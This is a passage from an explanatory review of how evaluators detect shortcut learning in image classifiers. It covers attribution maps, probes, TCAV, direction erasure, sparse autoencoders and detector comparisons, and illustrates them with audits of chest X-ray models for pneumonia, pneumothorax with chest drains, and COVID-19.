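| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are median ratings. SmoothGrad did have some effect, because people who saw its maps rated the shortcut model one point lower than those who saw only predictions, with or without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so they were unsure about the model and did not reject it. Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores gave it a median of 2. TCAV requires someone to name the concept in advance, so it helped to confirm a suspicion. (In the experiment with coloured bars described earlier, TCAV also raised a false alarm.)

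*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. A measurable difference would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a person with only one model might still not recognise it.

The horse tag fits this pattern. The researchers found it by examining attribution maps for photographs that contained it, but they didn't rely on the maps to prove that the classifier used it.

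### Tracing a prediction to the training images

If the shortcut is missing from a test image, an evaluator can look for it in the training images. Bacha and George (2025) combine two methods to do this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They first score how strongly each training image influences a particular test prediction, and then map which pixels in the training image account for its influence.

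To measure influence, they calculate how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on the training image, and do the same for the test image. If both changes point in a similar direction, training on the first image should help with the second. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients of the error, g:

S = cos(g(training image), g(test image))

The gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image then gives the map.

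Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep. They left the test images unchanged, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in the test image, which gave no hint of the cause. The most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and their maps highlighted the square rather than the sheep. That focus suggests the network relied on the square. The square's presence in those images shows little by itself, because the researchers had put it there.

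They also tested the maps by intervening on training. They chose 50 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found 20 influential images for each, giving 1,000 pairs. They kept only the most important 20% of the pixels in each influential image, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network on the altered image for one more step. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%.

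These results show that the maps identify pixels that affect training, but not that a person would discover an unfamiliar shortcut by using them. The planted square was easy to see, and the researchers knew about it. A faint noise pattern from a scanner could affect training just as much without standing out on the map.

### Comparing the rankings of image regions

People can't recognise every signal in a medical image by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares attribution maps statistically. To test whether a model that diagnoses disease relies on the patient's sex, an evaluator needs that model, a reference model trained on data in which sex and disease are roughly unrelated, and a model trained to predict sex.

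For each test image, OSCAR computes a map from every model, divides it into regions and ranks the regions by their average score. The median rank of each region across all the images gives one overall ranking per model. If the model under test relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex classifier. Some resemblance is innocent, because all three models may favour the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses the reference ranking to predict each of the other two, and correlates the parts that it fails to predict:

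partial correlation = corr(e_test, e_sex)

Here e_test and e_sex are the differences between each model's actual ranking and the one predicted from the reference.

Achara and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces labelled for blond hair, chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lung, and brain scans labelled for Alzheimer's disease. The suspected signal was sex in all three. With ResNet50, the partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 for faces, 0.90 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

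Such high figures are unsurprising for faces and X-rays, because sex matched the label in 99.5% of the training images, so a model trained on them is nearly a sex classifier. It is more informative that the correlation fell as the researchers added exceptions such as blond men. It eventually became negative for faces and moved towards zero for X-rays, while worst-group accuracy rose. By contrast, a probe identified sex from the face model's representation almost equally well when exceptions were rare (AUROC 0.98) and when the data were balanced (0.97).

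The researchers also used the maps to change the predictions. They reduced the influence of regions that OSCAR linked to sex inside the network and increased the influence of regions linked to the task. The table shows ResNet50's worst-group accuracy before and after this change, and with the same weights moved to the wrong places.

| Images | Unchanged | Weighted by OSCAR | Weights in the wrong places |
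|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |

For faces, this is good evidence that the method found regions that mattered to the model. The X-ray result is much weaker, and with a second type of network the weights slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on X-rays. Achara and colleagues suggest that no fixed set of regions separates fluid from signs of sex, because fluid can appear in different places and signs of sex, such as the shadow of breast tissue, spread across the image.

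OSCAR doesn't require anyone to see the signal, but someone must suspect in advance that the model relies on sex, record sex for each image and have enough data to train the reference model. The images must also be aligned so that the same region contains the same part of the body. The method's p-values probably overstate the certainty of its results. Their calculation assumes that regions are interchangeable, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map.

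### The right place, the wrong property

Even an accurate map shows only which part of an image affected the prediction. Suppose a map of a skin photograph highlights the lesion and leaves the ruler dark. The model could be using the lesion's irregular border, which is a legitimate signal, or a colour cast from the clinic's camera that is easiest to detect on dark skin. The map would highlight the lesion in either case. Similarly, in the glaucoma experiment, a model that saw only the optic disc may have relied on the disc's size, which does not indicate the disease.

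Comparing regions across models has the same limitation. A diagnostic model and a sex classifier might both depend on the lower part of a chest X-ray, the first because fluid collects there and the second because of breast tissue. The reference model removes some of this overlap, but similar rankings still don't prove that the models use the same property.

When two properties occupy the same part of an image, an evaluator can test them separately by changing one at a time. For example, to check whether a model relies on the camera's colour cast or the lesion's border, the evaluator could shift the colour of the whole photograph while preserving every outline, and then smooth the border while preserving the colour. A large change in the prediction after the first edit would suggest that the model relies on colour, even if the attribution map looked the same before and after.

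## Reading and editing what the model represents internally

Properties that look alike on an attribution map, such as a lesion's border and a camera's colour cast, may affect the model's internal representation differently. Evaluators train probes to check whether the representation encodes a property, and edit the representation to check whether the prediction depends on that property.

### Training a probe

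To train a probe for rulers, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Freeze the trained model so that nothing in it can change.
2. Run photographs through it and save the representation of each one, usually from the last layer before the prediction.
3. Record which photographs contain a ruler.
4. Fit a small classifier that predicts the ruler from the saved numbers alone.
5. Test the classifier on held-out photographs.

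The classifier is usually a logistic regression:

P(ruler) = σ(v · z + b)

Here z is the representation, v is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Evaluators keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one might compute the property from information scattered across z, even if the model had not computed it. The same method can test whether a model encodes which laboratory prepared a tissue slide, or whether a language model encodes that a statement is deceptive.

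Suppose a model for chest X-rays represents each image with only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and its final layer adds them to get a score for disease. The difference z₁ − z₂ is positive for men and negative for women, so a probe can identify the patient's sex perfectly. But adding 1 to z₁ and subtracting 1 from z₂ moves the probe's score towards "male" and leaves the disease score unchanged, so the model encodes sex without using it to score disease.

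Suppose the final layer computes 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ instead. The same edit raises the disease score by 1, so this model does use sex. The probe is equally accurate for both models because it uses only the representation, not the final layer's weights.

### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally believe they can't see race in these images. On chest X-rays from three collections, the AUROC for each racial group was between 0.97 and 0.99, and it was between 0.91 and 0.98 when they tested each network on the other collections.

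The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. If Black patients in the data had a different average weight or different diseases, for example, a network might predict race from those. They tested how well such facts predicted race without the image:

| Information | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
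| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

Image quality didn't explain the result either. The networks still predicted race from X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. They usually predicted race almost as well from one ninth of an image as from the whole, so masking one region wouldn't remove the signal. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUROC of only 0.75. This may be because disease contributes more than the other tests suggest, or because the network had fewer images to learn from.

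Race is harder to predict from some kinds of scan than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, generalised poorly, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

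Training a network to predict race from X-rays can show that the images contain information about race, but not what a network trained to detect disease does with that information. Gichoya and colleagues went further, writing that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They based this on earlier reports of unequal performance and acknowledged that their own experiments had not established any new disparities.

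### Encoded, but used?

Gichoya and colleagues had also trained a new prediction layer on top of a frozen disease model, and the layer could predict race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated this test on four frozen networks, using 127,118 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. One network had learned to detect disease in all patients, another to detect it only in white patients, and a third to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet. The fourth had random weights.

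| Frozen network | AUROC, white | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was never trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to use race as a shortcut to disease. But a probe could predict race from its features about as well as from those of the disease models. General-purpose image features apparently preserve enough information about an X-ray for a probe to recover race.

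Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. A model can't use information it doesn't encode, so a negative result would be reassuring if the probe were good enough to find the information. A positive result doesn't show that the model uses the information, however accurate the probe is. Without the ImageNet comparison, readers could easily have taken an AUROC of 0.78 as evidence that the disease model had learned about race.

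The researchers therefore looked in other ways for signs that the model used race. They first resampled the test images to balance the racial groups and correct for differences in age and in how common each disease was. Before this correction, the model wrongly classified 23% of ill Black patients as having no finding, compared with 20% of ill white patients. Afterwards, the rate was 20% for both groups. But a gap remained for fluid around the lung, which the model detected in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected white patients.

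Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as a network trained on disease alone, which suggests that race and sex added nothing useful. The two could also have performed alike because the disease network already had this information, but Glocker and colleagues argue that its probes would then have predicted race as well as the combined network did. The combined network's average AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher. This is good evidence that the disease network encoded race less strongly, though a weakly encoded signal can still influence a prediction.

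Finally, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which representations vary most. In the combined network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. In the disease network, the first direction separated the diseases and had no obvious pattern by race or sex. However, statistical tests showed that the network's output for fluid around the lung was shifted for Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but couldn't rule it out. The gap could also come from label errors, for example if doctors had systematically misdiagnosed some groups, and resampling can't correct such errors.

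### Do performance gaps follow the encoding?

If a model uses age as a shortcut, versions that encode age more strongly should tend to treat age groups more unequally. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern by training 3,456 models on the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest X-rays, varying the disease, the demographic attribute, the training method, its settings and the random seed.

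For each model they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute and how unequal the model's errors were. For diseases, the gap was the difference between two groups in the share of missed cases. For "no finding", it was the difference in the share of ill patients whom the model declared healthy. The correlation between encoding and gap was strong for the combinations they highlight:

| Prediction | Attribute | Correlation |
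|---|---|---|
| No finding | age | 0.82 |
| No finding | sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lung | race | 0.71 |
| Air around the lung | sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations support this, but they come from models that also differ in other ways. For instance, a training setting that makes a network preserve more detail of every kind could strengthen its encoding of age and separately change how many cases it misses in each age group. The researchers acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

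*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown et al., 2023) proposes a more controlled version called ShorT. The evaluator trains versions of a model that encode the attribute to different degrees. One way is to add a second prediction layer for age and train the shared representation to make age easier or harder to predict. The evaluator then measures the correlation between how strongly the versions encode the attribute and how large their fairness gaps are. The paper applies the test to chest X-rays and then to the diagnosis of skin conditions.

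Suppose probes predict age from three versions of a model with AUROCs of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. If the share of missed cases differs between young and old patients by 3, 8 and 13 percentage points respectively, the gap grows as age becomes easier to predict from the model's representations, and the model probably uses age. If the gap is about 8 points in all three versions, it more likely comes from something else, such as harder cases in one age group.

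However, penalising a network for encoding age may also remove signs of disease that are more common in old people, so the model may miss more cases among them. ShorT can also overlook a shortcut that harms both groups equally, because it measures the difference between them.

A small fairness gap at one hospital doesn't guarantee a small gap at another. Yang and colleagues tested their models on other datasets and measured how fairness on the training dataset correlated with fairness elsewhere, for 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five, where models that were fairer on the training dataset tended to be less fair elsewhere. For example, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly declared ill men and women healthy at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for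 women and 0.8 higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Probes were useful for choosing a model in advance. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, picking the model whose representation encoded the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps on average than picking the model with the smallest gap on the original dataset. The paper reports extremely small p-values for this, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, which exaggerates the certainty. Weak encoding also isn't desirable for every disease. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex is a direct cause and a model should take it into account.

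### Measuring the effect of a direction

A more direct test of use is to ask how the output would change if the representation contained slightly more of the property. The weights v of a probe supply a direction for this. Researchers call v a concept activation vector when the property is a concept that people can name, such as "striped" or "contains a ruler". The method TCAV, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, measures the model's sensitivity along this direction:

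S(x) = ∇f(z) · v

Here z is the representation of image x, and ∇f(z) is the gradient of the output with respect to z. A positive S means that a small step towards the concept would raise the output. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this happens:

TCAV = (number of images with S(x) > 0) / (number of images tested)

In the two-number model, the direction for sex is (1, −1)/√2, which has length 1. The gradient of z₁ + z₂ is (1, 1), so S is 0 and the model doesn't use sex. The gradient of 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ is (1.5, 0.5), which gives an S of about 0.71 for every image and a TCAV score of 1.

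Even a small effect can produce a score of 1, because the score depends only on whether S is positive. A final layer that computed 1.001z₁ + 0.999z₂ would also score 1, although sex would hardly affect its predictions. Evaluators should look at the size of S as well as the score. They also need to check that v represents the concept they had in mind, which is harder.

### Probes that learn shortcuts

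A probe is itself a learned model, so it too can rely on a spurious signal. If most of the photographs with rulers also show pen marks on the skin, a probe for rulers may learn to detect ink. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how often this happens, using probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, on the representations of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.

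Their procedure for horses was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses and collect 50 that it mistakes for horses.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these 50 mistakes from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of which contain horses.

The second probe had never received an image of a horse, so it could learn only what had misled the first probe, perhaps grass or fences. Yet averaged over all 148 objects, such probes classified 74% of the test images correctly, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

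The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. The ordinary probes therefore probably got much of their accuracy from the same accompanying signals.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than chance. Some of this drop may come from the artificial look of the pasted images, as it did when Xiao and colleagues swapped backgrounds. Probes trained only to mark which parts of the image the object covers did worse with the original backgrounds, at 63%, but fell only to 59% with random ones. Maps of the probes also showed that several probes for buildings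 responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because they were detecting sky.

Overlap between concept directions could explain why TCAV wrongly indicated that the network used colour in the experiment with coloured bars. If the direction for "red" also points partly towards "horizontal", a step in the "red" direction will change the output of a network that uses only orientation.

The directions still have some value. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved representations along the direction for "dog", the scores for dog breeds rose for about 70% of images. The scores for most other classes rose for about half, as we would expect if the concept were irrelevant to them. But this result was easy to check because ImageNet has labels for 117 dog breeds. An evaluator with a probe for rulers has no such set of labels, and would need test images in which rulers and pen marks occur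 separately.

### Erasing a direction

Instead of nudging the representation, an evaluator can erase a direction from it completely and run the rest of the model on what remains:

z′ = z − (z · v)v

The formula subtracts the part of z that lies along v, which must have length 1. Suppose a patient's representation in the two-number model is (5, 1). The disease score is 5 + 1 = 6, and the probe uses the difference, 5 − 1 = 4, to classify the patient as a man. Erasing the direction for sex changes the representation to (3, 3). The difference is now 0, so the probe can no longer detect the patient's sex, but the disease score is still 6.

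With the final layer that computes 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, erasing the direction lowers the score from 8 to 6, so the model had been adding 2 points to this patient's score for being male. Unlike a TCAV score, erasure measures how much the direction changes each prediction. Evaluators can also repeat a group test with the direction erased to see whether the gaps shrink.

A change in the prediction is convincing evidence only if the erased direction represents the right property. If a probe for rulers has partly learned to recognise suspicious lesions, which tend to have rulers beside them, erasing its direction will remove some of the evidence of cancer, and the prediction will change even if the model ignores rulers. Erasure can also change the prediction by producing a representation that no real photograph would produce. As a control, the evaluator can erase random directions of comparable importance.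 The evaluator can also check that the model still recognises cancers in photographs without rulers.

An unchanged prediction is ambiguous too, because the property may survive elsewhere in the representation. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The embeddings still clustered by gender after researchers removed the apparent direction of gender. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove race from medical images, because they found traces of it in every region and at every level of detail.

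Researchers can also remove a property during training. In the adversarial method that Yang and colleagues tested, a second network tries to predict the property from the representation while the main network learns to prevent that prediction from succeeding. This method gave the smallest average fairness gaps on outside data. It is less useful for checking an existing model because it produces a new one. If the new model detects disease equally well without encoding race, race was unnecessary for the task, but the original model may have used it anyway.

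### Switching off features

Erasing a direction requires someone to suspect a property and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each representation as a combination of a few items from a long list of directions:

z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The directions d are the same for every input, but the amounts a vary. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once, so most amounts are zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature. They interpret a feature by reading the inputs for which its amount is largest, and they can switch it off by subtracting its contribution aᵢdᵢ from the representation.

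Marks and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, called SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession matched perfectly, so the classifier could use either. Nobody could tell which one it used from the training data, which had no exceptions, such as male nurses, for a group test.

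The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person read examples of the text that activates each one.
3. Let the person decide whether the feature belongs to the task. A feature for hospitals does, while one for the word "she" does not.
4. Switch off the features that don't belong, and test the classifier again.

For the final test, Marks and colleagues used biographies in which gender and profession were independent, so a classifier that relied entirely on gender would get only half of them right. Switching off the features that a person had judged irrelevant made the classifier much better at recognising the profession and much less dependent on gender. They used the balanced biographies only to measure the result, so the method could in principle work even when no counterexamples to the shortcut exist.

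The change in performance is evidence that the classifier used the features Marks and colleagues switched off. A person still has to choose the features by reading examples, and a feature for pronouns is easier to recognise than one for a faint difference in writing style. For an image model, someone would have to notice that the photographs activating a feature all came from the same camera. The autoencoder may also spread one property over several features or combine two properties in one, so switching off a feature can remove too little or too much.

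### When detectors disagree

Evaluators who have a model's representations but can't run or edit the model can choose from many detectors. The software package ShortKit-ML runs several of them on the same data. Cajas and colleagues compared 13 detectors, including linear probes, clustering, statistical tests, fairness measures and methods that look for examples a classifier learns slowly.

They first made artificial representations from lists of random numbers, some of which they shifted by a chosen amount between two groups, so they knew whether there was a shortcut to find. With no shift, three of the detectors still reported a shortcut every time. Four others never reported one, however large the shift. The researchers attribute this to the artificial data, which lack the training behaviour or predictions that those four need. When they required at least seven of the 12 detectors usable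 on these data to agree, there were no false alarms, but they missed the smallest shift, of 0.2 standard deviations, and detected only those of 0.5 or more.

The researchers then examined representations of chest X-rays from seven networks, using 2,000 CheXpert images for each. Between six and eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, and six or seven flagged race. Excluding the three detectors that always raise an alarm, three to five of the remaining ten flagged sex and three or four flagged race. On photographs of celebrities, where blond hair, heavy makeup and a label for attractiveness are strongly related to sex, seven of those ten detectors flagged sex.

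Linear probes flagged sex in six of the seven networks and race in none, while clustering flagged both in all seven. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks may encode sex, which affects chest anatomy, along a single clear direction, and race across many weak or nonlinear patterns. On this view, an evaluator who used only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the representations contained no information about race.

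That is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. Glocker and colleagues did read race from CheXpert representations with a linear layer, with an AUROC of about 0.78, but they had 76,205 training images. Cajas and colleagues had far fewer and counted a probe as positive only if it passed a fixed threshold, so they could have missed a real but modest signal. Thresholds certainly hid some differences, because the detectors gave identical patterns of results for age and race in every network, which Cajas and colleagues attributed to the cut-offs.

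The evidence for race is also weaker than the number of detections implies. For one network, RAD-DINO, five of the 13 detectors flagged race on MIMIC-CXR, but three of those always raise an alarm. A fourth, which examines frequencies in the representation, always raised an alarm on artificial data with 512 numbers per image, and RAD-DINO produces even more, 768. Discounting these four leaves only the detector based on clustering.

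The package defines a shortcut as information about a sensitive attribute that remains in the representation once the label is known. Even full agreement would therefore show only that the model encodes this information, and Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model relies on it. Their comparison also can't show how the networks encode race, but training the same probes on more images would show whether the missing signal was nonlinear or just weak.

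## Chest X-ray detectors, where several checks were combined

Researchers have applied nearly all of these checks to chest X-ray models, often using images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software labeled the images by searching radiologists' reports for 14 findings. A network called CheXNet did well at detecting pneumonia in this collection, but its developers tested it on held-out images from the same hospital.

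### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for a deep-learning model in radiology. They added 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table shows the AUROC for pneumonia.

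| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models trained at a single site did worse at the other. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to rule out a real drop.

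The model trained on both sites has a strange set of results. It scored 0.931 on the pooled images but no more than 0.805 on the images from either site alone. The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward, and the labelling software there also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospital was therefore a confounder:

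look of the image ← hospital → pneumonia label

If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the pooled test set, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73% of the time. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospitals. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

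The researchers then trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that staff place beside the patient to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. Cropping it out wouldn't have helped much, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

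Training a model for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set as coming from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had black and white reversed.

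This showed only that the hospital was detectable and predicted the label. To test whether pneumonia models used it, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
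|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on the pooled images. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the models did about equally well on those images and in Indiana. More difficult patients in Indiana are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, because the Indiana test set was the same each time. The Indiana scores also fell as the imbalance grew, which suggests that relying on the hospital made the models worse at detecting pneumonia. This is less certain, since the 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap widely.

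### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Zech and colleagues also warned that some signals accompany a disease at every hospital, so an external test won't expose a model that relies on them. They gave the example of pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung can collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out:

pneumothorax → diagnosis → chest drain

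The tube can be much easier to see than the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested for this shortcut in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), using a copy of CheXNet that Zech had published. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The researchers then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

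| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score depended mostly on those cases. For example, a model that found 95% of the cases with a drain and 45% of those without would find 85% overall. If it missed every case without a drain, it would still find 76%.

A patient with a chest drain has already been diagnosed and is being treated, so an alert from the model adds little. Patients without a drain include those whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The average therefore gave the most weight to patients who had little need for the model. The overall AUROC of 0.87 would be misleading in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted a drain.

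Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 90% of the model's positive predictions were correct for cases with drains, compared with 60% for those without. This comparison exaggerates the difference in detection. If both percentages count the same false alarms, the smaller group will have a lower percentage even when the model detects both groups equally well. For example, if the larger group's figure is 90%, a group with a quarter as many cases would have a figure of about 69%. Group size doesn't affect the AUROC in this way.

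Neither comparison proves that the model used the drain. Pneumothoraces without a drain may be smaller and therefore harder to detect, even for a model that ignores drains. In the same paper, a hip-fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. But a working drain lets the lung expand again, so some treated cases should be harder to recognise from the lung alone. The model's better performance on treated cases is therefore fairly strong evidence that it used the drain, though erasing drains from the images would have been a more direct test.

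*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used chest drains to explain why pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women. Men and women had drains at different rates, and once the researchers balanced those rates in the data, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant. An evaluator who had recorded only sex could have attributed the gap to anatomy and missed the models' reliance on drains.

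Finding the drain took a radiologist who knew what it meant. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such groups automatically by clustering the model's representations of the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. But the method didn't usefully separate the known groups in a collection of bone X-rays. A general difficulty with this approach, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, is that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so their representations may not separate the images by it.

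### The COVID-19 audit

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these models were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. They trained their own models the same way, with 408 positive X-rays from a repository of images from scientific papers and websites, and negative X-rays from ChestX-ray14.

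Here the source matched the label perfectly, whereas in the pneumonia data the hospital was only a strong clue to the label. Any consistent difference between the two collections could therefore serve as a shortcut. A group test by source was also impossible, because all the NIH X-rays were negative and all those from the other source were positive.

The researchers first tested the models on external X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where the models lost half of their predictive performance. They also trained models on the Spanish images and tested them on the first dataset. Performance again fell sharply, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region, but they came from two separate collections, assembled over different periods and partly at different hospitals.

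Performance can fall for reasons other than a shortcut, so the researchers tested two. X-rays in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, while the labels on the Spanish X-rays came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, generalised no better. A shortcut was now the best explanation, but the researchers did not yet know which signal the models were using.

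The researchers used attribution maps to find signals the model might be relying on. They computed the maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many real X-rays as baselines instead of using just one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image borders, and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places. Still, a bright corner on a map doesn't show whether the model responded to a marker, the image's cropping, or the patient's position.

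To find out what differed in those places, DeGrave and colleagues trained two image generators. One made negative X-rays look like positive ones, and the other did the reverse. An image passed through both had to return to its original form. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

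These generators learned the differences between the two collections, unlike those in the later skin-cancer audit, which learned how a particular classifier behaved. The researchers therefore gave the converted X-rays to their COVID-19 models, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. But the conversion had changed both the lungs and the markers, so either could have caused the switch.

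Only manual edits could separate them. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray and left the lungs alone. In the negative image, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In the positive image, they fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by almost 280. As a control, the researchers swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Their p-values imply that four of these swaps had a larger effect than the marker swap on the negative image, and that none did on the positive image.

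The position of the shoulders was the other suspected spurious signal, because they tended to reach the upper edge of the image in positive X-rays and sat slightly lower in negative ones. Moving them to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised the log odds by 6.57, again far more than most random patches did. These results come from individual images, so they show that a marker or the position of the shoulders can decide a prediction, but not how often this happens.

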